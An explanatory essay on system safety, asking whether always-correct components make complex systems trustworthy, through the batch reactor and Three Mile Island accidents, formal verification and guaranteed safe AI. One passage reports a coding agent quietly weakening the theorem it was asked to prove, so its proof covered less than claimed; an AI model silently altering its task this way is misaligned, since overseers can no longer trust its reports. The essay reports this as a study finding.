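# Can machines that are always correct be trusted in complex systems?

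## Correct, reliable and safe: what the question asks

System safety is the branch of engineering concerned with accidents in whole systems, such as a chemical plant, an airliner and its crew, or a nuclear power station and the company that runs it. American aerospace engineers founded it in the 1950s as missiles and military aircraft grew more complex. Much safety work before and since has focused on individual parts, through stronger valves, spare pumps and better-tested programs. Taken to its limit, this work would produce parts that always do what their designers specified. Engineers and social scientists disagree about whether such parts would make the system around them trustworthy. Some of the disagreement arises because "correct", "reliable" and "safe" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech but quite different things in engineering. A chemical accident in England more than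 forty years ago shows the difference.

### The batch reactor

In October 1981, Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, described the accident in a staff newsletter, *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, which the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) keeps on its website. The plant belonged to another company. It made its product in batches, and a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to the reflux condenser, a heat exchanger that removes heat by turning vapour from the reaction back into liquid.

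The programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong on the plant, the computer should leave all the controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm. The rule seems sensible, since it stops the computer from making matters worse and hands the problem to people. One day, the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held every control where it was, so the flow stayed low. The reaction gave off heat faster than the condenser could remove it. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

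The computer did what its instructions required. "A fault" included one in the gearbox oil, "all controlled variables" included the cooling water, and the programmers had made no exception for the minutes after the catalyst was added. Freezing the controls is harmless only if the plant can safely stay in its current state, and a batch process passes through many states where it can't. Kletz blamed the breadth of the instruction and argued that engineers should consider each fault separately, for every mode of operation. The company had carried out a hazard and operability type of study, in which a team asks what would happen to a plant with more flow, less flow, loss of power and so on. But the team had treated the computer as a "black box" that would do what they wanted without their needing to know how it worked.

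Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a stronger conclusion from the same events in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She wrote that every component, including the software, had worked as specified, and that more reliable components would not have prevented the loss. Her own theory of accidents relies on cases like this one. Leveson and Stephanopoulos repeated the claim for chemical engineers in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (2014).

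Kletz's original account is weaker proof that accidents happen with nothing broken than its retellings suggest. The operators answered the alarm by looking for the cause of the low oil level, and found that the level was normal and the signal false. Something between the gearbox and the computer had gone wrong, and the operators spent the time they had finding that out. A perfect oil sensor, perfectly wired, would have prevented the release that day. The hazard would have remained, because a true signal of low oil or any other fault at the same moment would have had the same effect. The case is still good evidence for the narrower claim that a computer can turn a trivial fault into a chemical release by following its instructions exactly.

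### Failure, reliability and safety

A specification states in writing what a component must do and under which conditions. A component is correct if it does what its specification requires in every case the specification covers. The reactor computer was correct, judging by the evidence from that day.

Failure, the opposite notion, depends just as much on the specification. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines it as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function, as set by the stated requirements. By this definition, if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. If nobody has stated or assumed any requirements, there can be no failure, since any behaviour is acceptable.

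Reliability is the probability that something meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Engineers often express it as the mean time between failures. A program can be reliable without being correct, because it may run for ten years without receiving the input that exposes a mistake in it. A correct design may still fail when the hardware it runs on wears out. A perfect component would need to be both correct and reliable.

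Leveson defines safety, without reference to a specification, as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an event involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. People can count losses only after they happen, so engineers who want to prevent them work with hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident if conditions around it are unfavourable. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives a runaway reaction in a chemical plant as an example. In the batch reactor, the hazard was catalyst in the vessel with too little cooling. If someone had turned up the water in time, the hazard would not have led to a release.

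Under these definitions, a system can be reliable or safe without being both. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product to specification for years while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood. A railway signal that turns red whenever a connection comes loose is unreliable and makes trains late, but it is safe because its failures stop the trains. Engineers must sometimes give up some of one property to get more of the other. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, which may cause more damage.

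Software can go wrong in the same way. Leveson's (2004) lecture slides, *Software System Safety*, list three ways a program can contribute to an accident. The program may meet a requirement that is unsafe, the requirements may omit behaviour that safety depends on, or the program may do something beyond its requirements. Only the third involves the program departing from its specification. The reactor is an example of the first, and the slides give the rule that the programmers lacked: water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor, so the software must open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

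The order of the valves matters because the computer may freeze between the two steps. If the water valve opens first, a freeze leaves the reactor with cooling and no catalyst, which is harmless. Kletz's account suggests that the rule needs one more condition, because some water was already flowing when the signal came, but too little. A safe rule would have to require enough water before any catalyst, and somebody would have to know how much is enough. Even after an accident, a first attempt at writing the missing line of a specification can leave a gap.

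### Two kinds of accident

In Leveson's terms, a component failure accident results from one or more parts not doing what their designers specified. A component interaction accident results from the way parts act on one another, and can happen even when no part has failed. "Parts" here includes people.

The IChemE newsletter gives a clear example of a component failing. A microprocessor on an ICI plant was supposed to switch off all its output signals if the power was lost for more than 20 seconds. Instead, it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps, which upset the process. Kletz also described a computer that printed a long list of alarms after a power failure. Its designers had assumed that the operator would immediately press a button to shut the plant down, but he watched the list print and wondered what to do. Kletz did not blame him, and nothing in the account suggests that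 any of the alarms were wrong. The problem was that the designers expected the operator to act at once when he had too much to read.

The Mars Polar Lander is a better example than the reactor of a loss in which no part seems to have failed. According to Leveson, the spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this normal noise, but the landing software's developers had understood such signals to mean touchdown, so the software shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The craft crashed even though the legs and the software both met their requirements.

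A simple sum shows what perfect components could and could not achieve:

P(accident) = P(accident, and some part has failed) + P(accident, and no part has failed)

Perfect parts reduce the first term to zero. They do not shrink the second, and may enlarge it a little, because parts can still interact badly on days when one of them would otherwise have failed. How much perfect components help therefore depends on how large the second term is in real systems, which has to be estimated from accident records.

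The records will need careful reading, because the line between the two kinds is not always sharp. The batch reactor case involved a false signal, so strictly it belongs under the first term, although the false signal explains very little of what went wrong. The textbook chapter *What is System Safety?* draws the line elsewhere, between accidents that come from anomalous operation of a system and those that occur during normal operation. Its example of an anomaly is a chemical reactor that becomes abnormally hot. By that test, the batch reactor was operating anomalously even though its computer was behaving normally.

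The sociologist Charles Perrow identified two properties of a system that make bad interactions more likely. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that a disturbance in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. The reactor had some of both. Nobody had expected that a gearbox reading could hold back the cooling water, and the vessel overheated before the operators had finished checking the oil. Leveson borrowed Perrow's term "system accident" for accidents that arise from interactions, but Perrow meant several failures that interact in ways nobody foresaw.

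### What "always correct" might mean

Calling a machine "always correct" could mean that it always meets its specification, always gives true outputs, or always does the right thing in the circumstances.

To an engineer, a program is correct if it matches its specification. This is the only one of the three senses that anyone can hope to prove about a program in advance. The reactor computer was correct in this sense, but it reported a low oil level when the level was normal, because its instructions covered how to respond to signals and not checking whether they were accurate.

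A machine with only true outputs would have been enough that day, since a true reading would have raised no alarm. In general, it is enough only if those outputs give people the information they need. Kletz's book *What Went Wrong?* has an example in *Chapter 33. Control*. A plant relied on a water supply for firefighting, and an alarm was to sound if the pressure fell, so that staff could make another supply available. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the line stayed under pressure and the alarm did not sound. The alarm was correct, because the pressure at the instrument was normal. However, the designers wanted to know whether water was available, and the device they had built measured only pressure.

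Acting rightly requires far more. A reactor computer that always acted rightly would have kept opening the water valve, whatever the gearbox signal and whatever its written instructions. To do that dependably, it would have to consider the stage of the batch, the heat of the reaction, the chance that a sensor was wrong and the time the operators would need. System safety requires designers to consider the same things. To assume that a machine always acts rightly is therefore to assume much of the answer, and whether it can be trusted becomes largely a question of definition. But a machine can choose the best action open to it and still lack the power to prevent a loss. Two machines may each choose well on what they know and still interfere with each other, and people may ignore or misread a right answer.

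The question is hardest, then, for machines that always meet their specifications and for machines whose outputs are always true. Both standards are demanding, but neither requires a machine to be safe.

### Trust in a part and trust in the whole

In engineering, trusting a machine means relying on it with good reason, for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. People also rely on machines out of habit or because they have no choice, but that is not evidence that the machines deserve trust. The company had good reason to rely on its reactor computer to carry out the fault instruction, but not to keep a batch safe after a fault. The two kinds of reliance must have been easy to confuse as long as no fault occurred at a bad moment. Kletz ended his discussion with the reminder that "a computer can do only what you tell it to do".

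A system isn't necessarily trustworthy just because its components are. Leveson gives the example of a valve: an engineer can judge its reliability by examining it, but can't meaningfully call it safe without knowing what it connects to, because a component that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another. An untrustworthy component doesn't necessarily make the whole system untrustworthy either. Passengers can trust the railway with the oversensitive signal to keep them safe, though not to get them there on time.

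The argument that a plant is trustworthy because its parts are trustworthy has two premises. The first is that every part meets its specification. The second is that if they all do, the plant will stay out of hazardous states in the conditions it actually encounters. Tests and proofs of the parts support only the first premise, and in the reactor the second was false.

Four schools of thought differ mainly over what to do about that second premise. Advocates of correct components treat it as an ordinary engineering problem, and hold that careful specifications, backed by mathematical proof that the parts meet them, would prevent most accidents. Perrow held that nobody can make the premise true in systems with enough interactive complexity and tight coupling, so some accidents are inevitable however good the parts are. Researchers who study well-run hazardous organisations argue that skilled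 people who are alert to small signs of trouble can make up for what the designers missed. Leveson treats safety as a control problem, in which engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and work back to what each part, human or mechanical, must and must not do.

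## The case for correct components

Advocates of correct components start from a calculation. Suppose a system needs n parts, cannot do without any of them, and each part works with probability p over some period. If the parts fail independently of one another, then

P(every part works) = pⁿ

If a chain needs all 100 of its parts to work, and each works independently with probability p = 0.999 in a given period, the chain works with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. Each part fails about once in a thousand periods, but the chain fails in nearly one period out of ten. Making each part a hundred times less likely to fail (p = 0.99999) raises the chain's probability of working to about 0.9990, or one failure in a thousand periods, which makes the chain about 95 times less likely to fail. A large system therefore needs parts far more reliable than they would need to be if they worked alone.

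The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that the failure of one part doesn't change the chance that another fails. In a chain, dependence can raise the chance of a failure only slightly, because the chance that at least one part fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, here 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, compared with 0.095 from the formula. Dependence matters much more for backups. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n trials, both fail together at most once in n², provided that the failures are independent. Two pumps that each fail once in a thousand starts would then both fail once in a million. If they share a power supply that fails once in ten thousand starts, both fail about a hundred times as often as that. Engineers call this common-cause failure, the loss of several supposedly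 independent parts through one shared cause.

People are links in the chain too. If a chain has 99 parts that each work with probability 0.99999 and one operator who slips once in a hundred times (an illustrative figure), it works with probability 0.989, and the operator causes about ten of the eleven failures in every thousand runs. On this reasoning, machines should take over the tasks that people do badly, such as watching a steady dial for hours. But this calculation counts only the errors that operators make, not the errors they catch or how automation affects their ability to catch them.

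### The record

Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998, runs trains without drivers. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, in which programmers begin with a mathematical model of what the software must do, refine it step by step into a program, and prove at each step that the new version still respects the model. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), they wrote over 110,000 lines of B models and generated 86,000 lines of Ada code from them. After the proofs were complete, nobody found a bug in the software in three rounds of validation and testing, or in service up to the time of writing. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017), about the Paris transport operator, gives a figure of 150,000 lines of Ada, but the two figures may measure different things.

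The proofs took less labour than one might expect. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system safety mailing list, reports 27,800 proof obligations for line 14. These are the separate statements that must be true for the program to match its model. People had to guide the proof of only 8.1% of them, about 2,250, which took 7.1 person-months, not counting the work of writing the models.

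The modelling can expose dangers as well as coding errors. Bonvoisin recalls an earlier RATP system for which engineers wrote a mathematical model after the code existed. They found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them before the system entered service in 1989.

Most of this testimony comes from people who built, bought or sell the technology. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), which reports that the software still works after more than 25 years, is a vendor's announcement. There is also no otherwise identical line whose programmers took equal care but didn't prove their software correct, so we can't isolate the effect of the proofs. And a metro suits the method unusually well, because the software has to prevent only a few dangers, chiefly collision, excess speed and derailment over an unlocked switch, and a train can usually stop when conditions are uncertain.

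Compilers offer a fairer comparison. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a compiler bug can introduce an error into a program whose source code is correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, the team's tool for generating random programs. It reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and says that every compiler tested crashed at least once and silently turned valid input into wrong code at least once.

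One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. The testers, quoted in the blog post *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), wrote that they had devoted about six years of processor time to CompCert, and that as of early 2011 the version under development was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors. Every compiler except CompCert had bugs that they could find in the middle-end, the stage that reworks a program between reading it and emitting instructions. Because the testers were outsiders and used the same tool on all the compilers, this is the best single piece of evidence that proof removes errors that ordinary care leaves in. Later testing found cases in which CompCert stopped on an internal error, according to a comment below Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, but a compiler that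 stops does not produce a wrong program.

The evidence from aviation is the most extensive and the hardest to interpret. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts passenger and cargo jets into four generations by equipment and gives a ten-year average rate of fatal accidents for each. The rates for the third and fourth generations are for 2025, and those for the first two are the last values before those jets largely left service.

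| Generation | Since | New equipment | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with flight envelope protection | 0.04 |

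The rate fell by a factor of about 60, but much else changed besides the aircraft. Airbus itself credits regulation, better training and safety culture. In the 1980s airlines made training in crew resource management standard, teaching crews to work together and speak up about mistakes, and from the 1990s the industry focused on how airlines manage risk as organisations. Comparing the third and fourth generations in 2025 is fairer, because both flew under the same rules and in the same airspace. The newer jets had about a third of the older ones' rate, but the airlines that fly the newest jets may differ from those that fly older ones. Airbus also has an interest in the answer, since its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights. Its figures omit the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet settled the cause. Counting it would raise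 the average only slightly, because fourth-generation jets made around 21 million flights in that year alone.

The improvement came largely from new functions aimed at known dangers. Crashes into terrain by aircraft under full control fell by 87% between the second and third generations of aircraft, after cockpits gained navigation displays and terrain warnings. Accidents from loss of control fell by 91% between the third and fourth generations, whose computers keep the pilot's commands within limits the aircraft can withstand. These figures support giving machines particular tasks that crews do badly, but they provide much less evidence about the benefits of perfecting existing parts.

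### Proving the interactions too

The arguments so far don't address the batch reactor accident, in which the computer followed its instructions and chemicals were still released. Advocates of correct components reply that engineers can also specify interactions and prove them correct, mainly through assume-guarantee reasoning.

An engineer writes a contract for each part, stating assumptions A about its surroundings and guarantees G about its behaviour. The part satisfies the contract if it delivers the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold (A ⇒ G). *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to component datasheets. A motor's datasheet, for example, might give its torque only for a range of voltages. When engineers join the parts, they check that the guarantees of each, together with known facts about the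 environment, make the assumptions of the others true. If they do, all the guarantees hold at once, and nobody needs to look inside the parts again. *Pacti* (2023) explains that composing the contracts this way yields a specification for the whole system.

The argument can be circular. If each of two controllers guarantees good behavior only when the other behaves well, both may misbehave without breaking their contracts. Engineers can avoid this by showing that both controllers start in a good state, and that each keeps its guarantee for the next moment as long as the other has kept its own until now. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) warns that designing contracts, particularly circular ones, is much harder than using existing ones.

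An invented example shows what the check can do. A heated tank receives gas from upstream and has two controllers from different suppliers.

The vent controller opens the vent whenever the pressure is above 5 bar and closes it otherwise. Its supplier guarantees that the pressure will never reach 6 bar, assuming the heater is off whenever the vent is open. With the heater on, the liquid would give off more vapour than the vent can release.

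The heater controller turns the heater on whenever the liquid is below 80 °C and off otherwise. Its supplier guarantees that the liquid will never cool to 75 °C, where it starts to set, assuming the vent is closed whenever the heater is on. An open vent would carry away too much heat.

Each supplier proves its own controller correct, and both proofs are sound. Four situations can arise once the controllers share a tank:

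| Pressure | Temperature | Vent | Heater | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bar or less | 80 °C or more | closed | off | both hold |
| above 5 bar | 80 °C or more | open | off | both hold |
| 5 bar or less | below 80 °C | closed | on | both hold |
| above 5 bar | below 80 °C | open | on | both fail |

Both assumptions amount to the same condition, that the vent is never open while the heater is on. Each supplier expected the other's device to ensure this, but neither device does. In the last row, both controllers follow their specifications exactly, but neither guarantee applies any longer, so the pressure may pass 6 bar even though nothing is broken.

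To check the heater's assumption, an engineer tries to prove it from the two controllers' rules. The heater is on whenever the temperature is below 80 °C, so the vent would have to be closed at all such times. But the vent opens whenever the pressure is above 5 bar, so the proof fails. At 5.2 bar and 78 °C, for example, both devices are active. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) explains that variables that only describe how the parts connect become irrelevant to the system's contract, so software can eliminate them. Eliminating the vent and heater leaves an assumption about the tank itself, that a pressure above 5 bar never coincides with a temperature below 80 °C. A chemical engineer can see at once that this is false, because opening the vent cools the liquid.

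Someone still has to check for conflicts between correct components. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) defines components as incompatible when every possible environment violates at least one of their assumptions. The two controllers would count as compatible, since they would work together in a tank where high pressure and low temperature never occurred at the same time. Engineers also have to judge any repair. If they keep the heater off while the vent is open, they preserve the pressure guarantee, but the liquid may set during a long release, and they must decide whether that is acceptable for the plant.

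This method could have caught the faults behind some of the accidents that critics cite against correct components. For the Mars Polar Lander, a contract that listed the legs' spurious signals would have contradicted the landing software's assumption that any signal meant touchdown. But the method compares only what people have written down. The two suppliers in the example each recorded what they expected of the other's device, whereas the instructions given to the reactor's programmers didn't cover cooling water after catalyst was added.

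### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues extend this approach to AI systems, where engineers often can't write a specification for the part at all. Nobody has a formal definition of "pedestrian" in terms of camera pixels, so nobody can prove that a neural network always recognises one. Engineers can, however, define a collision for the car as a whole. The proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, therefore sets requirements for the whole system and has three components:

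- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks the system or its individual outputs against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

One proposed example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that could help produce a pathogen, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the AI system must provide a certificate showing that the risk from each sequence stays below a set bound. The AI's reasoning can be opaque because people need to trust only the certificate.

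The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, like those regulators already expect for aircraft and nuclear plants, rather than an absolute assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't establish such a limit, and that theory can make a large difference. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

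An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. The paper's first reply is to carry the uncertainty through the calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that has a proof of safety is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As with the chain, errors compound, so an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps lowers the guarantee to about 90%. The paper adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which seems right. It also argues, less convincingly, that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models are possible. It would, but people might not be able to read those models, and the paper concedes that a model that has to include human behaviour may not be both accurate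 and readable.

Dalrymple later directed Safeguarded AI, a programme built on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme had planned to fund specialised AI that could use its proof tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he had dropped this part because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the skills anyway. His successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the agency had moved the £18 million into the tools themselves. She also thought it less likely that countries would agree in time to let powerful AI act only through verified gatekeepers.

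### The cost of proof

The practical objection to proving components correct has long been the amount of work involved. seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, has only about 10,000 lines of C, but its verification involved about 70,000 proof goals, according to *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026). Specialists traditionally write such proofs by hand in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to this manual work than to any gap in the theory.

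AI systems can now do much of the work of writing proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. She gave it a finished proof for a closely related stage, which human experts had taken several months to produce. The new proof took about 96 hours, during which the agent often worked unattended, and ran to 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the old one. The comparison somewhat favors the agent, because the experts had to invent the technique it copied and Paraskevopoulou kept no record of her own hours. The agent had also stalled earlier when she asked it to complete an abandoned partial proof.

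Other work from 2026 suggests that her result was not a fluke. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reports that the same kind of general-purpose agent, given whole lemmas, got better results than tools built specially for proving. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent that proved more than 90% of its goals in code published after the agent's underlying model was released, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the proofs.

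Labour has become cheaper, but proofs still cost money. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* calls the price of running the models "prohibitively high", and *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) still treats generating proofs as a central bottleneck. The cost also recurs, because a change to a program or its specification can invalidate the existing proof, as *ProofCoder* (2026) points out. For software updated every week, the repeated cost may matter more than the price of the first proof.

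### What a proof leaves out

People who prove software correct tend to be frank about the limits of their proofs. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* reports that the proofs for line 14 covered only the properties relevant to safety-critical functions. A proof about a program also doesn't cover the computer that runs it. Dolle (2007) explains that in train control at Siemens, the B method protects against errors in the program's design, while a specially coded processor protects against calculation errors. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* describes another proved system whose correct behaviour depends on the "absence of failure of its components".

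The theorem may be weaker than its readers think. When Claude Code had trouble with programs that never finish, it quietly removed a condition from the statement it was meant to prove. Paraskevopoulou found out only when she reached the top-level theorem. The proof assistant accepted the proof because it was valid for the altered statement, and her final result covers only programs that finish. The risk grows when machines also write the specification. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), agents turned a requirement in ordinary language into code, a formal specification and a proof.

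Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge gaps between the mathematics and the world. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to predict whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. And a measurable stand-in for "harm" may match actual harm in ordinary conditions, then stop matching it once a capable system starts optimising against the measure.

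In Ammann's view, as machines take over more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. They will also need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system they are actually using.

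## The case that some systems will fail however good their parts

Checking contracts between components works when people can list what each part expects of the others. For two controllers on a heated tank, four situations cover every case. A nuclear power station has one or two thousand valves alone. Perrow argued that nobody can work out in advance all the ways its parts may affect one another, and that a serious accident is therefore bound to happen eventually. He called such an accident "normal" because it follows from the system's structure, though he accepted that it may be very rare.

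Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* summarises the argument, which starts from the premise that nothing people build or run is perfect. Failures can begin in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Engineers know this, so they add alarms, buffers and backups, which deal with most single failures. Occasionally, though, two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, combine in a way that no designer anticipated and no manual or training course covered. The combination gets past the safeguards and baffles the operators. If the system also has no slack, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.

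### Complexity and coupling

The argument applies only to systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling, so using it requires recognising both properties. Perrow listed features of each.

| Aspect | Complex interaction | Linear interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Equipment stands close together | Equipment stands apart |
| Connections | One part serves several others | Each connection has one use |
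| Subsystems | Linked to one another | Separate |
| Substitutes | Few | Easy to find |
| Feedback loops | Many | Few |
| Controls | Several purposes, with effects on one another | One purpose each |
| Information | Operators infer the state from indirect readings | Operators see it directly |
| Understanding of the process | Limited | Extensive |

| Aspect | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
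| Timing | The process can't wait | Delays do little harm |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Changeable |
| Methods | Only one reaches the goal | Several do |
| Supplies, equipment, staff | Little to spare | Some slack |
| Buffers and backups | Only those the designers provided | People can often improvise others |

A chemical plant is an example of complex interaction. To save fuel, designers use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can upset a seemingly unrelated one. On an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown in the middle doesn't combine in any surprising way with a breakdown near the end.

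Perrow placed industries on a chart with interaction on one axis and coupling on the other. He expected normal accidents in the corner that is both complex and tightly coupled, where he put nuclear power stations, nuclear weapons, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions. Dams are tightly coupled but linear. When part of a dam fails, nobody may be able to stop the flood, but engineers can understand what happened, and the cause is a broken component. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since they can replace a teacher or dean and can usually delay or reverse a bad decision. Assembly lines are linear and loosely coupled.

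An industry's position on the chart can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once technology allowed controllers to assign aircraft to narrow routes and enforce separation rules. Perrow also considered the jet engine simpler and more linear than the piston engine.

### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Perrow wrote a paper on its organisational side for the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) and returned to the accident in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981).

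In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank on the high-pressure circuit, called the pressurizer, keeps the pressure steady and normally holds some steam above its water. It has a relief valve on top.

At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, probably because a faulty valve had let water into the compressed-air lines controlling the plant's feedwater purifiers. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but radioactive decay keeps heating a core after shutdown, and something has to carry that heat away. Backup pumps started, but the valves on both of their lines were closed, perhaps since a test two days earlier, so no water got through for eight minutes.

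Because less heat was leaving the core's circuit, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it was meant to. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for the next two hours and 22 minutes.

A light in the control room led the crew to believe that the valve had closed. Engineers had added the light after an earlier failure of the same valve, but it showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close.

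About two minutes in, as the pressure kept falling, the emergency pumps started on their own and injected some 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that if the crew had left these pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the relief valve open. Instead, the crew cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute because the water level in the pressurizer was rising.

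Their training explains why. Instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid", because without its cushion of steam they would find the pressure hard to control and might damage the system. They also took a high level in the pressurizer to mean that the core below had plenty of water. This is normally a sound inference, but that morning the water around the core was boiling. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the pressurizer's level rose while the core was losing its coolant. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel was always full in normal operation, so such an instrument seemed unnecessary.

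The crew could have caught the mistake from other readings, but they had an explanation for each. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe was usually hot. An operator blamed a sudden spike in pressure on a faulty instrument, and some instruments were faulty. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the computer that printed them fell an hour and a half behind.

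After 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with the water. The crew turned them off to prevent damage, which stopped the circulation of coolant through the core. The top of the core came out of the water and overheated. At 6:22 a.m. someone closed a second valve behind the one that had stuck. One operator later testified that they did it because they could think of nothing else to try.

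More than half of the core melted, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactivity. The NRC puts the average dose for the two million people nearby at about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, nearly the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The plant lost feedwater and the relief valve stuck open. The pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency injection. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the crew shut off the leak after about 20 minutes, before it did any damage. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later wrote about both events in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained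 to Take*.

Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer to investigate, and his superior, Dunn, took up the matter. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, dated 9 February 1978, Dunn told the company's licensing manager that operators must keep the injection at full flow until it could keep up with the reactor's heat on its own. An NRC official had pointed out that January that operators were likely to cut the injection too early, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had worked out the sequence on paper. The President's Commission found that neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed any of this on to the companies running the plants.

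Perrow traced the memo through Babcock & Wilcox. It went to the division that dealt with customers, because a pressurizer that goes solid interrupts service, and some of the company's experts feared that keeping the injection on would cause this. The memo stayed there for months. An engineer finally met the head of the division at a water cooler and asked about it. The head answered in passing that there was no problem, and the engineer wondered which of the two dangers he meant.

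The Commission treated the handling of the warning as a failure of communication, but Perrow thought it was normal. Power companies were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, and only after the accident was it clear that this warning deserved priority over the rest. The right instruction was also hard to write. Babcock & Wilcox sent its customers the new rule after the accident, but within months it proved dangerous at another plant, and the instructions went back to something closer to the old ones.

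The memos are nevertheless a problem for Perrow's 1981 claim that normal accidents are unanticipated, incomprehensible and impossible to prevent, because several people had anticipated this one in some detail. The Commission added that, based on the probabilities in a 1974 federal safety study, the industry should have expected an accident of this kind within its first 400 reactor-years, which it had already passed. Three Mile Island is therefore better evidence about organisations than about the limits of human understanding. People had worked out the interaction, but nobody got that knowledge to the control room in a form the crew could use during the accident.

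### What perfect equipment would have changed

*Accidents, Normal* counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Perrow's earlier account suggests that he meant the water in the purifiers' air lines, the closed feedwater valves, the relief valve and the light that was supposed to show its position. If every piece of equipment had met its specification, the air lines would have stayed dry and the relief valve would have closed, and either would have been enough to prevent the accident.

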